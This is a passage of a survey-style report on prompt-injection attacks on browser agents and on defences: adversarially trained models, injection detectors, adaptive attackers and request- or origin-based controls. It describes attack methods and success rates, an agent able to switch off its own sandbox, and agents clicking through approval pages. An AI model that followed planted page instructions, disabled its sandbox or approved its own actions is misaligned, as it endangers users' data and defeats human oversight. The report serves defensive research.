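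Cursor's agent could switch off its own sandbox, so the sandbox worked only as long as the model left it on. This case calls for a different kind of access control, one that stops the agent from changing its own permissions, as operating systems have long done with ordinary programs.

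## Late 2025 to October 2026: more resistant models and detectors of injected text

A web page can mislead the model even when the control server requires a login. Model developers tackled this problem by training models to ignore instructions planted in the content they read. If the training worked well enough, most of the attacks on Comet, Atlas and Browser Use would fail whichever framework ran the model.

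In December 2025 OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). The comparison suggests the best argument for relying on better models. People bank and shop online despite scams because losses are rare enough to tolerate, and a model that failed just as rarely might be good enough to use for banking and shopping.

### Training against an automated attacker

OpenAI built a model, GPT-Red, to attack its other models. It works towards a goal by sending an attack, observing the response and trying again. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* describes the training as self-play, in which GPT-Red attacks, other models defend, and both improve over time. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI now uses GPT-Red directly in training the models it sells.

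This training made the models more resistant to attack. An early version of GPT-Red discovered "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. They succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Hacker News (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

A direct injection comes from the user, who tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect injections succeeded more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates from August 2026 of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*), so about 2.9% succeeded. OpenAI calls several of its browsing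 and developer-tool benchmarks "saturated" at over 97%, but a company whose agent opens thousands of unfamiliar pages would still care about the remaining 3%.

### Anthropic's browser tests

Anthropic publishes separate figures for browser use in its system cards, the test reports it releases with new models. In late 2025, it reported that an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The rates for the older Sonnet 4.5 were 13.8% and 1.9%.

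The September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Anthropic kept these scenarios out of training and used a program to check whether each injection succeeded. The models ran in Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's own products.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
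|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% | 0 of 110 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% | 1 of 110 |

Auto mode adds two safeguards, and an attack has to get past both. Probes inspect each page or tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. A classifier then checks each action the model chooses and blocks dangerous ones.

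These are the best published results for browser agents, and they support the case for better models. However, zero successes in 1,100 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.27% if the attempts were independent. Because attempts within the same scenario resemble each other, counting each scenario only once is more cautious, and it raises that limit to about 2.7%.

Anthropic also reused attacks that red-teamers had developed against the older Opus 4.7, without adapting them to the newer models. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, while a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93%. Probes cut the stronger version's success rate to 18.21%, but with 200 attempts per scenario it still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.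 Anthropic considers this test much more favorable to the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios.

In the browser test, 20 of the 29 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came after an older model, Opus 4.8, had taken over. This happens when a filter for dangerous cybersecurity or biology content stops a request. Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts, and attacks succeeded in roughly 17% of those, compared with about 0.9% of attempts where Fable 5.1 kept the task. The difference may partly reflect which scenarios triggered the filter. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and rated all of them low in severity.

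The columns without safeguards are the closer guide for a company running an open-source framework. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but a framework that sends pages straight to a model has only the protections that its developer or the model's provider adds. The framework's design can also change the rates.

Comparisons between laboratories are harder because each uses its own tests. Gray Swan's shared benchmark is an exception, although it covers coding, tools and desktop control rather than browsers. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 1.0% of cases against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant competing model. Most other models fell between 24% and 53%. The benchmark also changes over time. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 at its release, while the September card reports 4.8% on a version with 670 new attacks and nine new scenarios.

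### How a detector reads a page

A detector is a separate program or model that examines the page for text aimed at the agent. If it runs before the agent, the framework can withhold a flagged page from the agent, though this adds a short delay. If it runs alongside the agent, the framework must hold the agent's next action until the result arrives. The check in Browser Use 1.0 runs after the task has ended, so it can report an attack but not prevent it.

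Injected text is difficult to detect because ordinary pages are full of legitimate instructions. A detector can also learn the wrong pattern from its training data. If the attacked pages are mostly forum posts and the clean ones mostly news articles, it may learn to recognise forums rather than injected text.

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with 38,675 pairs of pages, identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. The group, from Perplexity, Purdue and Rutgers, extended BrowseSafe, an earlier set of 14,719 pages.

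Most of the injections came from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages, removed duplicates, and had three language models vote twice each on every remaining page. They kept pages with at least four of the six votes. Other models then replaced names and private details but left the injections unchanged. After further checks, 32,187 of the final pairs contained injections from live pages, and the other 6,488 came from BrowseSafe.

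About a quarter of the injections are in user-generated blocks such as comments, compared with 1.4% in the web-crawl study by Khodayari and colleagues. A deployed agent opens forums, shared documents and email that a public crawl largely misses. Like the crawl, the collection covers subtle attacks poorly. The injections' wording is explicit on 96% of pages, and the set excludes any injection that the voting models failed to recognise. The collection also doesn't show how many of these pages harmed a user.

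The group used 29,500 pairs to train two small detectors called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for text and one for screenshots. Training minimised this quantity for each pair:

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is the same page without the injection, and f is the detector's score. The BCE (binary cross-entropy) terms penalise a wrong classification of either page. The last term penalises the detector unless the attacked page scores higher than the clean one by about the margin m. Only the injection can produce that difference, because the pages are otherwise identical. In use, the text detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and takes the highest score, so one planted sentence can trigger it anywhere on a long page.

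### False alarms

Chen and colleagues compared their text detector with sixteen models that received a written detection policy. F1, a score out of 100, combines the share of attacked pages caught with the share of flags that were correct. The false alarm rate is the share of clean pages flagged.

| Detector | F1, HTML | False alarms, HTML | F1, accessibility tree | False alarms, accessibility tree |
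|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 92.98 | 5.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.55 | 13.82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 89.67 | 19.13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.44 | 4.84% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 66.92% | 72.61 | 71.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | 23.39 | 4.73% |

Llama's low false alarm rate means little because it also missed most attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on other pages. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, which is cheap enough to run on every page, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

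Even 5.77% is a high false-alarm rate for an unattended agent. If a task involves 20 clean pages and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9423²⁰, or about 70%. With GPT-6 Astra as the detector, it is about 95%. Chen and colleagues also tested a stricter threshold, which reduced the false-alarm rate on accessibility trees to 1.24%, and so the chance over 20 pages to about 22%. However, the share of attacks missed, calculated from the published scores, rises from roughly 8% to 17%.

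### What changes when a page changes format

Converting a page to another format can remove or alter an injection. To compare formats fairly, Chen and colleagues checked that every injection appeared in the HTML, the Markdown (a simple text format), the accessibility tree and the screenshot. If an injection was missing from any of these, they moved it to another part of the page and tried again.

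Detection still varied with text format and type of attack. In Markdown, the detectors caught 14 to 16 percentage points fewer attacks that tried to change the model's role, override its preferences or lure it with supposed tools, but only about 4 points fewer blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions. GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single text format and 87.68% in at least one of the three.

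Some models were worse at detecting injected text in screenshots than in text formats. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 78.43 on its best text format to 37.53 on screenshots, while BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector reached 93.32. Framework developers should test their detector on the same input the agent receives, because checking the HTML offers little protection if the agent reads an instruction inside an image.

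### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

The group also ran fifteen of the models as agents on the attacked pages. Together, they had flagged 74.15% of the injections they followed as agents when separately asked to classify the page. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, GPT-5.5 on 1.97% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

This supports adding a separate detection step, even one that uses the same model. Such a step could in principle have stopped about three quarters of these failures, though with many false alarms.

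Sonnet 5's rate is far above the 0.28% in Anthropic's browser test, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the tests counted different things. Chen and colleagues instructed the agent not to pause for confirmation and counted any movement towards the injected instruction, including adopting an imposed tone or answer format. Anthropic counted an attack only if its checker confirmed that the injection had succeeded. When Chen and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the attacker's whole goal, Sonnet 5's rate fell to 2.05%.

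### An attacker that learns from each failure

The 2.05% came from replaying injections exactly as found. Chen and colleagues then built BrowseSafe-Adapt, which revises an injection until it works.

1. It places the original injection on the page and runs the agent in a sandbox with synthetic private data.
2. A checker compares the agent's answer, and any changes to files or messages, with the attacker's goal.
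3. If the attack failed, one model reviews the run to find out why, and another rewrites the injection's wording, format or position.
4. The sandbox returns to its starting state for the next attempt, up to 64 in all.

The program sorts earlier attempts by strategy and sometimes starts over from the best ones, which keeps it from repeating small variations of one idea. The group tested 1,024 tasks on each of seven models.

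| Model | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | After up to 64 attempts, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
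| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column matters most for an agent with logins, since it covers goals such as sending a message rather than only giving a false answer. The first column is almost useless for choosing a model because Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 look equally safe there, even though the adaptive attacker achieved the last column's goals more than three times as often against Kimi K2.

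Adding a detector made attacks less successful, but most still succeeded when the attacker could rewrite the injected text and try again. Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where it blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. With rewriting, the attacker's success rate was 60.35% after eight attempts, compared with 78.91% without the detector, and 84.18% after 64 attempts, compared with 93.55%. In nearly all the successful attacks, the detector had missed the rewritten text. The detector also blocked some legitimate tasks, lowering the agent's completion rate on clean pages from 97.85% to 91.21%.

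This result supports Vardanyan's 2025 argument that such filters make attacks less likely to succeed but don't eliminate any class of them. However, it comes from one of the weaker models. Far fewer attacks might succeed against a detector combined with a model that already resists most of them.

Real attackers rarely get such detailed feedback. Anthropic notes that they usually don't know the target's set-up and that repeated attempts increase the risk of discovery. These obstacles are smaller with open-source frameworks, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy running a likely model. The attacker also doesn't have to guess the model exactly, since attacks succeeded against all seven models on 284 of the 1,024 tasks, though with different wording for each model.

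A user might not notice such an attack either. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something despite the detector, the agent also completed the user's task.

### One per cent, a hundred times

If each hostile page succeeds 1% of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Published test results can differ widely from what this formula predicts.

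| Test | Success rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5, BrowseSafe-Adapt | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, BrowseSafe-Adapt | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2, BrowseSafe-Adapt | 0.59% | 64 | 31% | 95% |

For BrowseSafe-Adapt, the rate per attempt is that of the original injection. The formula overestimates the risk when successes cluster in a few scenarios, as they did for Fable 5.1, where all 29 successful attacks fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios. The formula underestimates the risk when the attacker learns, because each rewritten injection can have a better chance than the last. Sonnet 5 stayed below the prediction even against an attacker that learned, which suggests that many of its tasks were hard to attack.

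Clustering doesn't change a company's expected number of losses, but it makes them happen together. Suppose an agent visits the same hostile page 100 times, with a 1% chance that the attack works on every visit and a 99% chance that it works on none. The expected number of losses is one, the same as with 100 independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of working, but the company will have either 100 losses or none. An agent that checks the same supplier's site every day is closer to this case than to independent attempts.

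### What a cheaper or open-weight model gives up

Browser agents consume a lot of text, which makes cheaper models tempting. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens. At that price, an agent that sends 10,000 tokens at each of 20 steps costs $1.60 per task in input alone, or $16,000 for 10,000 tasks.

Cheaper models sometimes resist prompt injection better than more expensive ones. Sonnet 5 did better than the more expensive Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's browser test, and Luna did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's. A model's maker isn't a reliable guide to its resistance either, since the older Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse than Sonnet 5 under adaptive attack.

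The adaptive attacker succeeded most often against the two models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. It got them to change something on its behalf in about nine tasks out of ten, compared with fewer than one in twelve for Sonnet 5. It succeeded almost as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, so open weights alone can't explain the high rates. Both open models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist better.

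A company that runs an open-weight model also lacks the provider's safeguards, such as Anthropic's probes and action classifier, and has to supply and update its own detector. Attackers can download the same model and make unlimited attempts against it without a provider noticing. However, page contents and customer data can stay on the company's own machines, which may matter more to some companies than injection rates.

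The framework's interface doesn't show the difference. The agent fills in the same forms after the switch and would still pass a test on harmless pages. Before changing the model, a developer would need to test the new one with attacks written for it. Otherwise, the developer would need to assume that a determined attacker can control the model's choices, and use other means to limit what the agent can do.

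## November 2025 to October 2026: limits enforced outside the model

A company can instead assume that its agent's model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and use ordinary code to limit what the agent can do. The company can inspect and test these limits before the agent runs, and keep them when it changes models.

### A planner that never receives the page

Willison proposed one such design in 2023. One model, the planner, decides on the steps from the user's request and never receives text from a web page. A second model reads pages but can't act. The planner refers to whatever the second model finds by a name such as `amount`, without receiving the value. Text planted in a page can corrupt the value, but it can't add a step to the plan.

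Mudryi and colleagues recommended this separation in their audit, citing benchmarks in which it reduced successful prompt injections to 0%. On the web, however, the planner has to write its plan before the browser loads a page, and so before it's clear whether a login form or an error message will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planner writes a program with branches for likely situations. The model that reads the page identifies which situation applies, and the program follows that branch.

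This allows an attack called branch steering, which doesn't require the attacker to plant any instructions. A fake button or hidden element leads the page-reading model to report the wrong situation, so the agent takes a harmful branch that was already in its plan.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested this with 74 attack set-ups in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*. The attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent and 87.8% of the time against the branching-plan system that Foerster had helped design. Separating the planner therefore did little against this attack. The agent also needs limits on what each branch may do.

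### Narrow agents with limits in code

Vardanyan argued in November 2025, after a year of running a commercial agent, that prompt injection makes general-purpose autonomous browsing unsafe. Companies should instead build agents for single jobs and have the framework's code restrict them. An agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, for example, should be able to connect only to the customer database and Salesforce. Vardanyan describes three types:

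- An assistant agent reads and summarises pages but has no tools for clicking, typing or opening tabs.
- A research agent may click and type, but only on listed sites and never on elements labelled "send", "post" or "delete".
- A data-entry agent fills in particular forms and often can't leave the site.

The framework can also remove parts of a page before the model receives it. For example, a recruiting agent that uses LinkedIn can't leak the user's messages if the framework removes the inbox.

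Developers can add most of these limits without help from the sites their agents use. Vardanyan supports the argument with a test of ability, in which the agent completed 45 of 53 WebGames challenges, but reports no test against attacks. The rule about labels looks weakest, because a site may call its delete button "Remove" and an attacker who controls a page can call a harmful button "Continue". An allowlist is stronger if its code is correct, but Browser Use's was not in May 2025. Even a correct allowlist doesn't restrict what the agent does on a permitted site.

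### ceLLMate: rules for requests instead of clicks

A click at screen position (246, 1023) can open a message or delete it, depending on the page and the screen size. Navigation rules are also easy to get around. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *CELLMATE* that a Browser Use agent blocked from opening Hacker News directly could still reach the site by searching on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

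However, the browser normally has to send an HTTP request to a website's server to change anything on the site, and the form of that request shows what it will do. On GitLab, `POST /-/user_settings/ssh_keys` adds an SSH key, whichever button triggered it. Meng's group built ceLLMate, a Chrome extension that checks these requests.

Suppose a company asks its agent to open the newest message in the Invoices folder of its webmail and enter the invoice as a bill in its accounting site.

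1. Each site publishes an agent sitemap, a file that translates requests into actions such as "read message", "send message", "create bill" and "pay bill".
2. The site's developers or the company's administrators write rules that allow an action, forbid it or attach a condition, such as a maximum amount.
3. A model receives the user's task and the descriptions of the rules, but no web page. It picks the smallest set of rules the task needs, here for reading messages and creating bills, and the user confirms them.
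4. The extension checks every request. It allows the agent to read the invoice and create the bill, and blocks requests to send a message, pay a bill or contact an unrelated site.

Conditions can use values from the page, such as the total in a shopping basket. They can also include a count, because a limit of $50 per order would otherwise allow two orders of $49 each.

The threat model lets the attacker control parts of a trusted site, such as a product review, as well as whole sites of their own. It assumes that the agent can't change browser settings, open local files or use developer tools, and that no hostile extension is present.

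Choosing the rules is the step most open to mistakes. On 209 shopping, travel and software tasks, three models picked exactly the right set of rules 94% to 100% of the time. On shopping tasks with a limit such as a maximum price, they got both the rules and the values right 81% to 97% of the time. One model confused a wishlist with a shopping basket, so it withheld a permission the agent needed and granted one the agent didn't need. The user is supposed to catch such errors in the confirmation dialog.

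To test enforcement, Meng's group wrote 12 scripts that behaved like a completely hijacked agent on GitLab, trying to steal access tokens, delete projects and add an attacker's key, among other things. The active rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. This shows that the enforcement code works, but every script needed a forbidden action, so the result doesn't measure how often attacks succeed in general. The paper also gives no success rate for ordinary tasks under ceLLMate. The extension added 7.25% to the time for a series of GitLab pages when the sitemap had 100 entries, and 15% when it had 300.

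Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ceLLMate can't prevent the misuse of permitted actions. If the agent is allowed to create bills, planted text can still influence the amount, because the extension doesn't track where the number came from.

Zingrillo's group combined request checks with a separate planner in COBRA. The planner lists the requests and values that each branch may use, and a modified ceLLMate enforces the list. No attack in STEER-Bench, the group's own benchmark, succeeded against COBRA, and 97% of the tasks still worked when no attack was present. When the group switched off the protection that each test targeted, 174 of 199 attacks succeeded. On four other published benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

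This security can make more work for the user. If a task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA prompts for it before starting. Someone would have to type in the amount on each invoice unless the company had authorised the mailbox as a source of amounts.

### SOPGuard: asking before data crosses origins

ceLLMate checks what a request does, while SOPGuard checks where the data in it came from. Wang and colleagues first measured the problem with their benchmark, SOPBench. In most runs, the agent handles private data on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then does a harmless task on another, where an attacker has planted instructions to reveal the data. A run counts as a leak only if exactly the targeted data reaches the second site.

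ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, according to the published results. The open-source browser BrowserOS, running on GPT-5.4, leaked it in 3% to 42% of runs on Reddit pages, depending on the kind of data, and in 81% to 100% of runs on Google Forms. Forms often ask for personal details, so a planted request for them may stand out less there. When an automated attacker rewrote the planted text after each failure, the Reddit range rose to 31% to 73%.

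BrowserOS also leaked data without an attacker. In every run where a page embedded a frame from another site and the user asked for a written summary, the agent copied the frame's private data into the outer page. The group saw no such leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

The group built SOPGuard into BrowserOS. With the invoice task, it would work as follows.

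1. When the agent reads the invoice, SOPGuard stores the text with the webmail site's origin attached.
2. If the agent works out a due date from "30 days after delivery", SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data it used and attaches their origins to the new date.
3. Before the agent types anything into the accounting site, SOPGuard compares the origins of the text with the origin of that site.
4. They differ, so a pop-up names both origins, and the user clicks "Approve" or "Deny".

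SOPGuard could avoid asking the model by attaching every origin the agent has visited to each new piece of text. But that would cause many unnecessary pop-ups, because the agent's history covers many sites.

SOPGuard isn't entirely outside the model, because it relies on the model to identify which origins data came from. Wang's group scored the model's answers by their overlap with the correct origins, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 with data from two to ten origins, and GPT-5.4-mini did worse. An attacker can also try to make the model attribute private data to the wrong site. When the group tried this, the leak rate rose only slightly and the attacks took many more tries, but they accept that stronger attacks may exist.

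SOPGuard reduced the leak rate in SOPBench to zero, provided the user denied the harmful transfers. Task success showed no significant change on four benchmarks, but tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. The additional model calls also cost money.

### SPIDES: tracking what influenced an action

*SPIDES* makes a more pessimistic assumption about the model, treating its output as the attacker's choice as soon as it receives text that an attacker could have written. The attacker may run a website, post on a trusted site or control a frame embedded in one.

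The user keeps a list of trusted sites and has accounts only on those. The operators of these sites label the elements of their pages to show whether they vouch for the content and which origins may receive it. SPIDES then handles the invoice as follows.

1. The framework replaces the text of the message with a variable such as `[var_2]`, because an outsider wrote it and because it is private. The main model receives only the variable.
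2. The main model can pass the variable to an isolated model, which extracts the amount but has no tools. The answer comes back as another variable.
3. The main model can put a variable into an action without learning its value, which the framework fills in. If the main model instead reveals text from the message, SPIDES treats all of the agent's later actions as possibly influenced by an attacker.
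4. The framework checks each action against two rules and either carries it out or asks the user.

The first rule, *trusted action*, holds if neither the text revealed to the main model nor the input to the action contains untrusted information. The second, *permitted flow*, concerns private data. If R_ctx is the set of readers who may receive everything revealed so far, R_arg the set who may receive the data in the action, and o the origin of the target, it holds when

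o ∈ R_arg ∩ R_ctx

Clicking, navigating or submitting a form on a trusted site must satisfy *trusted action*, because the agent may be logged in there. Typing without submitting, or taking any action on an untrusted site, needs to satisfy only one of the two rules. This lets a user send an address to a new shop without an approval request, as long as no untrusted text has influenced the agent. It also means SPIDES may let an agent mistakenly send private data to the wrong site when no attacker is involved.

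In the invoice task, typing the amount triggers an approval request unless the webmail site has listed the accounting site as a permitted reader. Clicking "Save" also triggers one if the agent has revealed any of the outsider's text.

The SPIDES team built MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites, to test the system with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. The table combines the published results for different kinds of tasks and attacks, each averaged over five repetitions.

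| Model | Tasks completed: no defence | Tasks completed: SOPGuard | Tasks completed: SPIDES | Attacks succeeded: no defence | Attacks succeeded: SOPGuard | Attacks succeeded: SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% | 95.7% | 57.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 85.7% | 77.1% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
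| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 71.8% | 65.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 58.2% | 67.1% | 57.5% | 53.2% | 0% |

SPIDES stopped every attack. It lowered task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points on three models but not on the two Opus models. Without SPIDES, Anthropic's safety filters blocked some responses to documents containing passwords or phishing messages. SPIDES kept that content from the main model. Estimated model costs were $0.37 to $1.42 per task with SPIDES and $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

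The attack rates are so high partly because, once planted instructions reached the model, the test usually replaced its response with the attacker's chosen actions. The rates therefore measure the defences, not the models' own resistance. MicroNet also provides two advantages that a deployed agent would not have: correct labels on every page, and a simulated user who approves every harmless request and denies every harmful one.

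### When the invoice contains planted instructions

None of the three papers tests the invoice task, but their rules show what would happen if an attacker sent the invoice. The table assumes that both sites provide the necessary sitemaps and labels, and that the agent has already revealed the invoice's text and followed the attacker's instructions.

| What the agent tries to do | ceLLMate | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
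|---|---|---|---|
| Forward another message to the attacker from the webmail site | Blocks | Allows | Asks |
| Pay the bill immediately by clicking a button | Blocks | Allows | Asks |
| Type text from the mailbox into the attacker's website | Blocks | Asks | Asks |
| Enter the attacker's bank account number in the new bill | Allows | Asks | Asks |

SOPGuard allows the first two actions because no data crosses from one site to another. ceLLMate blocks them because the task doesn't require sending mail or making payments.

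The last row is the hardest case for all three systems. A forged invoice can contain the wrong account number without any instructions for the model. The agent copies the number correctly, as the user asked. SOPGuard and SPIDES ask for approval, but they would do the same for a genuine invoice. Either a person or the accounting site has to check the number against the supplier's known account.

### The criticism of SOPGuard

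The SPIDES team uses two MicroNet tasks to argue against origin-based rules. In the attack that moves a private recovery address into a public profile on the same social network, SOPGuard did not require approval, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES stopped it every time. Its rule for private data allowed the agent to type the address, because the address and the profile field share an origin, but required approval to save the profile.

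In the harmless task of copying a product name between two sites, SOPGuard issued 33 approval requests over 25 runs, with at least one in every run. SPIDES issued nine, all in four of its 25 runs.

The SOPGuard paper appeared in June 2026, four months before this criticism. Wang's group had the narrower goal of restoring the same-origin policy for agents, so leaks within one site were out of scope. The group also expected legitimate transfers between sites and added the pop-up so that users could allow them.

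SOPGuard allowed no leaks in SOPBench, but 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against it in MicroNet. Much of this gap is due to the difference in scope. SOPBench tests only leaks between sites, while in MicroNet 26 of the 56 attacks stay within one site, and half aim at actions such as an unauthorised purchase instead of a leak.

The criticism is convincing for an agent with access to a mailbox or a social network, where private and public areas share an origin. But SOPGuard has the practical advantage of working on existing sites without their cooperation.

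### Who writes the rules

ceLLMate relies on someone to describe every important action on a site. Meng's group wrote a GitLab sitemap by hand, covering 51 functions for managing projects. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, ceLLMate falls back to the protection the agent would have had without it. The group expects websites to publish sitemaps because they want to protect their users, and suggests that outside maintainers could help, as volunteers do with filter lists for ad blockers.

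COBRA includes a tool that explores a site and drafts a sitemap. The user has to approve the draft, and any later change to the file requires a new approval. Without a sitemap, COBRA can restrict only which hosts the agent contacts.

SPIDES needs even more detail because it relies on labels for individual elements. If a site on the trusted list has no labels, SPIDES treats all its content as trusted and public, including comments from strangers. If the user leaves the site off the list, SPIDES treats its content as untrusted but still public, so private messages there have no protection. A webmail provider therefore has to add labels before SPIDES can protect its users properly.

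A company whose agent does a narrow task has an easier job, because it may control the accounting site itself and can write a sitemap for the few other sites the agent uses. This adds a practical reason to Vardanyan's case for specialised agents, since a company cannot write rules for the whole web.

### Approval by a person

All these systems rely on a person at some point. ceLLMate requests approval once, before the task starts, in a dialog that lists the permissions in ordinary language. SOPGuard and SPIDES request approval during the task. In the MicroNet tests, SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task and SOPGuard 0.22. At the SPIDES rate, a company that processes 1,000 invoices a day would have to answer about 1,840 requests.

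Vardanyan warns that frequent approval requests lead people to approve them out of habit. Neither the SOPGuard tests nor the SPIDES tests measured this. A user who approves everything would remove all of SOPGuard's protection. SPIDES would still keep planted text from the main model while the text stayed hidden, but if the agent revealed it, the user would approve whatever the agent did next. ceLLMate would still block forbidden requests, unless the user had also approved overly broad rules at the start.

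Approval also has to be out of the agent's reach, since some agents click through approval pages themselves.

SPIDES's completion rates overstate how many tasks an unattended agent would complete, because they include tasks that needed approval. When no one is available to approve an action, the agent has to stop or queue it. A queue could work well for invoices, since a bookkeeper can check a day's bills together, but it would be less useful for booking a flight whose price may change within minutes.

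Comparing systems by their number of approval requests is fairer if all of them have to provide the same protection. The SPIDES paper therefore added approval requests to the other defences wherever they lacked a check. With a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard on every model.

### Tasks that depend on page content

Hiding untrusted text works best when the agent can do its job without reading it. An agent can forward a message without knowing its contents, but it has to compare prices to choose the cheapest of five offers. In MicroNet, 15 of the 56 tasks depended on untrusted or private content in this way. SPIDES completed 92% to 98.7% of them, with approval where its rules required it.

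Some designs let the isolated model return only a restricted answer, such as a number or a choice from a list. This keeps instructions away from the main model, but a false number can be enough for an attack. UCM, an earlier defence of this kind, stopped all the planted instructions in MicroNet, but 43% to 63% of attacks that used false data succeeded. In one task, a fake price could make the shop the attacker wants look cheapest, so the agent might choose it without being told to. SPIDES blocked these attacks because revealing the price triggered its restrictions, and the simulated user then denied the harmful request.

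### Screenshots, generated code and current frameworks

SPIDES supports only agents that use accessibility snapshots. In a screenshot, trusted and untrusted text are part of the same image, so the framework would have to cover parts of it before the model received it. SOPGuard labels the output of BrowserOS's text-reading tools, so an agent that used screenshots would need a new way to record where words came from. ceLLMate doesn't have this problem, because a click leads to the same request however the agent captured the page. But it doesn't check WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates.

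Code written by the model is another obstacle to enforcing limits outside the model. SPIDES always blocks tools that run code in the browser, because it can't predict what the code will do, but Browser Use 1.0 has the model write Python at every step. A ceLLMate extension could check the browser's requests, but code that contacts a server directly would bypass it. So a company would also have to restrict the network access of the machine running the code.

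All four systems are research software. SOPGuard runs in a modified version of BrowserOS, ceLLMate is a separate extension, and SPIDES and COBRA have published code. None of the papers reports that Browser Use, Skyvern, Stagehand or Playwright MCP has adopted any of the four.

The controls described in Browser Use's documentation are coarser. A developer can restrict which sites the agent visits and where the framework types secrets, but these settings don't distinguish creating a bill from paying it, or track whether an outsider's text influenced the payment. Google has gone somewhat further with Agent Origin Sets, which Meng's group describes as a list of sites that marks each one as read-only or writable for the agent. An invoice agent could have read-only access to webmail, which should prevent it from forwarding messages, but it would still need write access to the accounting site.

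## May to November 2026: attacks on current frameworks, and how much the framework matters

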